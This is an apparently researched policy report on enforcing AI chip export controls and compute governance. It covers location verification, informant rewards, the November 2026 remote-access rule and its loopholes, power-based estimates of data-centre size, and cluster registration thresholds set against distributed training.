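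No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is almost twice as far, so this chip can't be in China. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because a busy network causes delays too.

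The method therefore works well for southern Malaysia and badly for Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, say early versions are precise to within a few hundred miles. They recommend using location checks to decide which chips to investigate first, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country. Even a rough list could help BIS because it has so few officers abroad.

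Location checks need chips that can prove their identity, landmarks close to the data centres and a rule for chips that don't respond. Part of the technology exists. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and in December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that can show customers which country their chips are in. Tang and Tran found that Nvidia's location feature appeared to work only on its Blackwell generation.

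### Rewards for informants

Large-scale smuggling involves employees, brokers and freight companies, any of whom could report it. CNAS recommends paying them for tips, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, does. The SEC has awarded informants over $2.2 billion since 2011. Each informant gets between 10% and 30% of the penalty, so CNAS calculates that their tips helped the SEC win between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

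CNAS thinks several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million. On the SEC's scale, the informant in such a case would receive between $20 million and $60 million, a strong incentive for a warehouse manager or a salesman to report it. However, the money has to come from someone the US can fine. A large manufacturer can pay, but a small intermediary abroad may have closed by the time BIS hears about the smuggling.

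BIS would need authority from Congress to pay rewards, and it would need investigators to follow up the tips. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act for this purpose in April 2025. It is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill in late 2026. CNAS also wants Congress to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

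### The Chip Security Act

Of those three bills, the Chip Security Act has come closest to becoming law. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

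The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that exporters could comply through signals from the chip, site inspections or sworn statements from companies. The Act's effect will depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts, because sworn statements would add little to the end-user statements sellers can already request.

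Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But on 30 November it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, so that the US government can audit where their chips are.

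After that announcement, it is hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it may not work against an owner who wants to hide a chip. Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for customers who want to monitor their own machines, and when Nvidia introduced it, the company did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

Nvidia also argued that there was little diversion to prevent. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it. In October 2026 the company conceded that the authorities and the press had found some, but called it insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power China already had. That may be true of the chips covered by guilty pleas, but it would not be true of Epoch AI's median estimate or, if prosecutors prove their case, of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment.

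Cost is another objection. Industry executives say mandatory tracking would discourage exports and give Chinese competitors more of the world market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals from the chip are the cheapest of the permitted methods. This eases the concern about expense more than the concern about losing customers, some of whom may not want an American company reporting on their data centres. That risk is smaller while buyers can't get enough Nvidia chips, and it will grow if Chinese alternatives improve.

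### Chips already sold

These measures mostly affect future sales. Today's owners could be asked to declare their chips in a new registry, but someone holding smuggled chips would have no reason to do so. Many older chips lack location software, and their owners would have to install it.

The Chip Security Act would let officials learn where a smuggled chip is, but finding it would not bring it back, and the act gives them no means of switching it off. They could trace the chip to the company that exported it and stop that company from buying more. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to confirm that it has a valid licence before connecting. The requirement would apply only to new chips, so the hundreds of thousands that may already have reached China would keep running.

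## Renting chips from abroad

A company that rents chips never takes delivery of them, so it can train a model on hardware that it could not legally import. A location check will confirm that an Nvidia server is in Malaysia, but it won't show whether the jobs running on it come from Beijing.

US export rules apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. When a Malaysian cloud company buys H100s, the chips go from the factory in Taiwan to Malaysia and stay there. A Chinese customer sends its code and data over a network and gets back a trained model. BIS therefore used to advise, in guidance that WilmerHale quotes, that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

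In October 2023 BIS also restricted shipments to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. ByteDance then needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the rule did not expressly state whether a chip was "for" ByteDance if a Malaysian company bought it and rented it to ByteDance, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Most companies assumed it was not.

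### What Chinese companies rented

China's leading AI laboratories have kept using Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training, and many gained access to it through data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Under one planned deal, Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would have bought Nvidia chips with bank finance to provide computing power to ByteDance.

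American cloud companies also rented chips to Chinese companies. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

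The evidence on renting comes mostly from analysts and unnamed insiders. Renting appeared to be legal, so it produced no indictments or plea deals like those in the smuggling cases. The accounts agree that the practice was common, but they don't give a reliable number of rented chips. In November 2026, when the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made new restrictions likely, some Chinese companies contacted data centres abroad to reserve Nvidia capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider discussed doing the same, according to three people cited by Reuters in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The rush suggests that these companies could not easily replace Nvidia capacity at home.

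### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department made the first proposal, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks. It covered American companies and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips would not have had to check its customers. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended.

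BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, instead limited the number of chips in a country, regardless of who used them. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, and countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. It capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Those chips would need about 70 megawatts, a small fraction of the capacity that Patel described in Malaysia, although many data centres there hold ordinary servers.

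The caps had exceptions. According to BIS, a licence exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. Large companies from allied countries could get a general approval to build abroad, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside allied countries, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

A country cap can limit rentals without anyone identifying the customers. If Malaysia has only 50,000 chips, Chinese companies can't rent more than 50,000 there. The disadvantage is that a Malaysian bank competes for the same quota. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with the caps.

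BIS issued guidance in its place. Mondaq reports that the agency warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. An exporter that saw no sign of such uses could still argue that the sale was legal. The guidance focused particularly on data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s.

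Congress considered a more direct answer, Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of restricted technology. Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that physical export controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it when BIS acted without it that November.

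### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting. BIS has to enforce the rule, but it took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Treasury and the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, had disagreed in public, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China.

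The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 800 have about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the limit, so the seller needs a licence. On the rule's wording, the licence requirement covers all 2,000 chips, because it depends on who the data centre's customers are and not on which chips they use. The company would therefore risk delays to hardware for its other customers. If it rented the developer only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, it would stay below the limit.

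It could not get around the limit by renting the developer another 100 chips through a reseller, because indirect access counts. Work done for someone else's benefit also counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's introduction as covering a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company. An ordinary software start-up in Singapore that trains a model in Japan and sells it to a customer in Shanghai might therefore bring its own rented chips into the count.

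Putting 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka and running them together wouldn't help either. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the buildings don't need a dedicated cable between them.

It is less clear whether the data centre must add together all restricted companies' access or count each customer group separately. WilmerHale describes counting the access that restricted companies receive there, which suggests a single total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes access by one restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s, the Japanese company would exceed the limit on the first reading and be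 far below it on the second.

The seller needs a licence only if it knows about the restricted use, but US export law treats awareness that the use is highly probable as knowledge. Under the rule, the seller should also obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. In the Japanese case, Nvidia or a server builder could not simply accept an assurance that the customer list was confidential.

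The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese company had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but a year later signed one for 800 of them, BIS would treat the new use as a "transfer" inside Japan, even though no chips had moved, and the company itself would need the licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that sellers must warn buyers of this in advance.

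**Existing customers.** Data centres that were already renting this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what factors BIS will consider, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but received no answer by the deadline. The licensing policy may matter more than the limit, because BIS has approved 879,000 chips for sale to China and could approve large rentals too.

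There is one exemption by workload, for systems that only recommend products or content.

### The older rule, reinterpreted

The rule's introduction also says that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China had always covered some rentals. On this reading, a seller needed a licence if a restricted company bought the chips indirectly or would use more than half of a data centre's computing power.

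This test has no minimum size. If the Japanese data centre had only 1,000 H100s and rented 700 to the Chinese developer, the rental would be below 12 million TPP but above 50% of the data centre. Under the two tests together, a restricted company can rent freely only if it takes fewer than 758 H100s and no more than half the data centre.

BIS tells companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. The National Law Review treats this, somewhat sarcastically, as a retroactive ban. BIS could answer that its old advice concerned the cloud company's service, while the 2023 restriction concerned the seller of the hardware. The two positions are compatible in theory, but a seller who read both in 2024 could easily have concluded that rentals were legal, and BIS did not correct that impression while data centres went up across Southeast Asia.

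### Licences for particular countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their planned use in the data centre. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and it can add others. Stan reports that if a government tolerates evasion, possible responses include import restrictions, further licence requirements and blacklisting companies.

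A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need this licence, provided the exporter reports each month. According to National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS will thus receive some of the information a chip registry would contain about American companies in the five countries.

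The exception does not cover the limit on remote access. An American cloud company may bring 5,000 H100s into Malaysia without a country licence, but it still needs permission to give ByteDance access to 800 of them. This closes an obvious loophole, since ByteDance reportedly rented heavily from American clouds.

Lawyers disagree about whether the November rule created a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight describes the requirement as new, with an exception for approved entities. Legal 500 says the rule preserves the favourable treatment that BIS gave the country in July 2026, under which most shipments need a licence, BIS presumes it will approve them, and listed entities need none. Both summaries say that a licence is generally necessary and that approved companies are exempt, so their disagreement is probably about the history. Shipments to most of the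 Middle East already needed licences in 2025. BIS changed the UAE's country group in July, so the November rule may have had to restate, as a separate provision, a licence requirement that previously came with the group. The limit on remote access applies in the UAE as elsewhere, even to approved companies.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Aggregate TPP measures speed, so converting it into a training total takes two steps. The first is to divide by the bit length, which recovers the speed. With 16-bit numbers:

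12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

At 40% utilisation the chips perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

3 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That takes about 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s by National Law Review's estimate. As chips get faster, fewer are needed for the same computing power.

An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer that can train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, at the same utilisation, gets twice the FLOP from the same allowance.

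| Training total | Time at the limit, 16-bit | Time at the limit, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model | 4 days | 2 days |
| 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 147 days | 73 days |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A Chinese company could thus train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in about five months on chips that need no licence.

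The US rule limits how much chip capacity a renter can have at one time, but not how long the renter can use it. A renter that has used 12 million TPP for 386 days may start another training run the next day. A threshold on the run, like the EU's, would require someone to add up the renter's work over time and across providers, which the seller of a server can't do. The seller can ask how many chips a customer will get, because the rental contract already includes that number.

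A fixed stock of chips will allow more capable models as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year. At that rate, a model that takes 386 days to train at the limit today would take 64 days next year. With a threefold fall, it would take about 129 days. American companies get the same improvements and have far more chips. The limit is therefore better at keeping Chinese companies behind them than at preventing Chinese companies from reaching a particular capability.

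The limit of 12 million is less than half the annual small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule. This comparison makes the new rule look slightly stricter than it is, because the old allowance covered the chips a buyer could receive each year, while the new limit covers access at one data centre or a linked group.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and transfers of items. WilmerHale doubts that this authority supports every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. Congress described that bill as an expansion of the 2018 law. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts against it.

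The drafters seem to have anticipated this, since most of the rule regulates the hardware, not the rental. A seller needs a licence to ship a chip it knows will serve a restricted use, and BIS has long applied end-use controls of this kind to chips for Chinese supercomputers. The argument that the rule controls hardware looks sound for new shipments. It is weaker when a data centre changes customers, because BIS has to call the change a transfer even though the chip keeps the same owner and stays in the same rack.

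The 90-day deadline is weaker still. A Malaysian company that bought its chips legally in 2025 and has had the same Chinese customer ever since has neither shipped anything nor changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a company would break by carrying on without a licence. According to Legal 500, a company that does so faces "future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make companies comply, because a data centre operator that wants Nvidia's next chips needs BIS's goodwill, whether or not it would win in court.

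### Ways around the limit

Chinese companies have already begun seeking access to data centres in the US and Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China, Hindustan Times reports. The customer checks are meant to catch this, and the rule's introduction mentions restructurings and spin-offs as ways of avoiding the limit. But law firms describe the test for which companies are restricted differently. Most say it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day also includes companies that Chinese persons own or control. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its Chinese shareholders could be restricted under the wider test but not the narrower one.

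Ownership records may also leave out a lender that has a great deal of influence over a company without owning any shares. The Business Times reports that filings Reuters reviewed show an Alibaba subsidiary financing a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. The data centre has little reason to investigate, since it would lose a customer if it found a problem, and the seller sees only what the data centre passes on.

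Several unlinked providers are harder to deal with, because each can obey the rule. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten independent data centres would have 7,500 chips, enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If it used its own software to join the data centres and train one model, they might count as linked, but the providers might not know. It also doesn't need to join them for experiments, generating synthetic data or serving users, which all divide easily into separate jobs. Only someone who could compare the customer lists of all ten providers would see the total, and the rule doesn't assign that task to anyone. BIS could assemble a partial picture from the checks that sellers collect, if it asked for them and had staff to read them.

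National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms reach computing power rented in American data centres, because the chips there have never left the country. A Chinese developer could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without the licence it would need for 800 in Japan. This makes some sense, because American authorities can demand records from a company in Virginia and cut off its customers far more easily than they can in Malaysia. But they have to know who the customers are. The 2024 proposal, since abandoned, did too little about foreign clouds but would have covered rentals in America.

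Data centres could also use chips that the rule doesn't cover. A processor below the export thresholds, as the H20 was designed to be, doesn't count towards the 12 million. Chips from foreign designers usually do count, because BIS kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule, but Huawei's are the important exception in practice. BIS has warned that using Huawei's chips anywhere may break US law, but it can't threaten to cut off Huawei's supplies because it already blocks them. For now, scarcity is a stronger barrier. Hindustan Times reported that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, well short of demand. A data centre in Malaysia would have to compete for them with customers in China.

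Banks began reconsidering the loans for Aolani's chips within days of the announcement, before any licence decision. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". That seems likely for large training runs, since industry insiders say clusters big enough to train new models will be hard to find through disguised customers. Chinese labs can still rent chips remotely for smaller jobs that they can spread over many providers.

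## Clusters, networks, power and the size of facilities

The 758 or so H100s that a Chinese company can rent without a licence need about 1.5 megawatts, too little for anyone outside the data centre to notice. A site built to train leading models needs hundreds of times as much, and its owner can't easily hide the power and cooling equipment.

### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. When it knows which chips a site holds, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this formula:

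IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying server power by 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Server power is about 1.27 kilowatts per H100, including the chip's share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, to cover cooling and other losses at their peak.

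A hundred thousand H100s thus need 145 megawatts of IT power and 174 to 203 megawatts in total. This is more than the 140 megawatts that Epoch AI's simpler method gives, because the building has to cope with the hottest day of the year.

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws roughly 691 megawatts, as TechSpot reports from Epoch AI's map. That would be enough for about 400,000 H100s.

A site's power use is only a rough guide to its computing capacity, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts of IT power for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and Epoch AI expects that site to need 0.44 kilowatts each by late 2028. A given amount of computing is therefore getting easier to hide, though less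 so for a country that depends on Huawei's chips.

### How outsiders find and measure a site

Construction gives the earliest warning. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for tracked sites. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put up buildings.

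A finished data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Most backup generators burn diesel, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the public permit file lists the number of generators and their capacity.

Epoch AI's researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Images can also suggest whether a building is running. Epoch AI judged that one at Horinger was operating, based partly on the coloured traces that moving fans left in the picture.

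When Epoch AI doesn't know the chips, it works backwards from the cooling:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A cooling unit's capacity can be estimated from visible features such as the number and size of its fans. For seven cooling towers at one of Google's Omaha buildings, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, within 1% of the figure implied by a permit.

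Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where one was available. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 200 megawatts, the true value is probably between 143 and 280 megawatts.

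Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Comparing several sources reduces this risk. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

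Outside observers also disagree. Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. It is hard to check who is right. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the satellite images.

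Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so the missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden. But Epoch AI acknowledges a gap in its coverage of sites below 100 megawatts, which is enough power for around 50,000 H100s. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from outside, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

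Even a perfect estimate of a site's power would not show who uses the chips or how large a training run is. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them.

### Malaysia's plan to compare chips with electricity

Power data become more useful when a government also knows how many chips a site should contain. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in local data centres, legally imported AI chips and then shipped them abroad. The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that a planned law would make operators disclose their chip imports, power use, locations and largest cloud customers.

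This would fill a large gap in Malaysia's controls. The country has required permits for American AI chips leaving its territory since July 2025, but it requires no licence to import them and does not make data centres name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

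If a company imports 10,000 H100s for one site, they would need about 14.5 megawatts of IT power at full load. If the site never draws more than 5 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, still in their boxes or gone, and officials have a reason to visit. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed would have needed more than 70 megawatts if they were H100s, and anyone with both the chip counts and the power figures should have noticed the discrepancy.

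Smaller losses would be easy to miss. Tom's Hardware considers it virtually impossible to determine the exact number of chips from power use alone. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power, and the other equipment varies from site to site. Chips may also go uninstalled for a long time after import. An exact count would require a physical inventory or some way of tracking individual processors.

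Johari has since narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only chips covered by US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Other chips use electricity too, so officials will need to know about them before they can learn much about the declared ones from a meter reading. When he announced the plan, Johari did not specify whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Some operators provide only the building and its power supply, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips inside.

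The government also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. A company that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100, which makes it more expensive to make a data centre look busy after its chips have been removed.

The Digital Ministry expects to introduce the data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027. The delay matters less than it might, because Malaysia could still make inspection a condition for most of the industry before it is built. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects are operating, and The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the maximum demand of all 117 at about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the present capacity.

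### What a registration threshold does

A registration threshold requires owners to declare any cluster above a certain size. An undeclared cluster is then a violation in itself, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was computing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require every cluster faster than 16 H100s to be registered. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 6,000 times higher. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links of more than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together over a network.

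Governments would have 120 days to send an international body a register of each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to bring the clusters into facilities that inspectors can visit. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the body had certified their destruction.

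The number 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic but realistic, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.50 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, an unregistered cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty starts to monitor training. It would take about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which the treaty bans complete runs.

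Smaller unregistered clusters are harder to find. The power figures below use Epoch AI's formula for H100s, and the last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

| H100s | Total power | Can a government find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 174 to 203 MW | Yes, hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 17 to 20 MW | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.7 to 2.0 MW | Unclear |
| 100 | 170 to 200 kW | May be quite difficult below this size |
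| 16 | 28 to 33 kW | Likely to be challenging |

For the smaller clusters, officials would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and police investigations. Scher and colleagues suggest that registration could start with sites above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and move to those above 10,000 over the next thirty. This schedule would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give governments more time to hide the smaller clusters.

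### Training spread over many sites

A size threshold assumes that a large training run needs a large cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models training spread over many small sites and finds that it could pass every existing or proposed compute threshold, though it would cost more than training in one place.

Spreading the work across several sites would not change a developer's legal position. The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network, much as the US rule adds up "linked data centers". The EU and California count the computation in a run wherever the chips are. But officials might never learn of the run, because each site would look too small to matter.

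It is unclear how soon this could become a practical problem. The largest published run of the kind Rahman models used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A run would have to be about twice as large to reach the treaty's ban, 20 times as large to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 200 times as large to reach California's. Rahman took the main efficiency estimates from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large. Rahman considers the basic finding robust, but the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

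Some of the model's assumptions favour the evader, namely that the developer has enough good data to avoid repeating any and will keep an illegal operation going for as long as two years while inspectors look for it. Rahman says that shortening the run to six months would not change the overall finding and that the extrapolations are generally pessimistic about how well the training would work.

The paper calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" today. A company has little reason to pay it when the law requires only a report, but would have much more reason under a ban, so the finding is much more convincing for the treaty's limit than for California's. Rahman works at MIRI, which also produced the proposal the paper criticises, so this isn't an outsider's attack on compute governance.

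### Adding a limit on memory

The treaty's threshold counts a cluster's speed but not its memory, as TPP does in the export rules. Chips vary widely in their ratio of memory to speed. Rahman calculates that a cluster can stay under the threshold with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

The extra memory lets a site train a larger model on its own. If a model doesn't fit, the developer has to divide it among sites, which must exchange intermediate results over ordinary internet connections. These connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

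Rahman proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is what 16 H100s have (16 × 80). A cluster would have to be registered if it exceeded either limit. In the model, adding the memory limit cuts by more than 60% the size of the largest AI model that an unregistered site can hold.

An evader could respond by training a smaller model, but each amount of computation has a best model size, and a model far below that size gains little from further training. Dividing a larger model among sites avoids this problem but is less efficient and requires more sites. Rahman estimates that, to reach the same quality, the evader would need about five times as many sites, and that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more to develop.

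A 50% higher cost would not stop a determined government or a rich company. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, better methods would cancel the increase in less than five months. With the slower progress that Rahman assumes under a treaty, this would take a year. The fivefold increase in sites is more valuable, because every additional site needs equipment and staff that could reveal the operation.

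The memory limit would be easy to administer. Manufacturers publish the memory of each chip, so an inspector who has counted the chips can quickly calculate the total.

### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman compares the memory limit with five other measures. Apart from the modelled effect of the memory limit, these ratings are one researcher's judgement.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
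|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Chip registries rank highly because training across many sites is inefficient and so needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to rely only on the few chips a registry has missed. Registries will take years to provide this advantage because many chips already in use can't report their location. Whistleblower programmes could start immediately, but they are much less useful against a state, whose employees may have no safe way to contact a foreign authority.

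Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia each carried out up to 18 a year under their last treaty. Rahman argues that finding one site could yield evidence about the others, and that inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because closing one might not stop the training.

The two rejected measures concern the network. Slower connections would hinder this kind of training, but a government would have to cut everyone's internet speed far below what households have now. Monitoring traffic would burden people less but achieve very little, because most traffic is encrypted and its volume alone would not reliably distinguish training from ordinary use.

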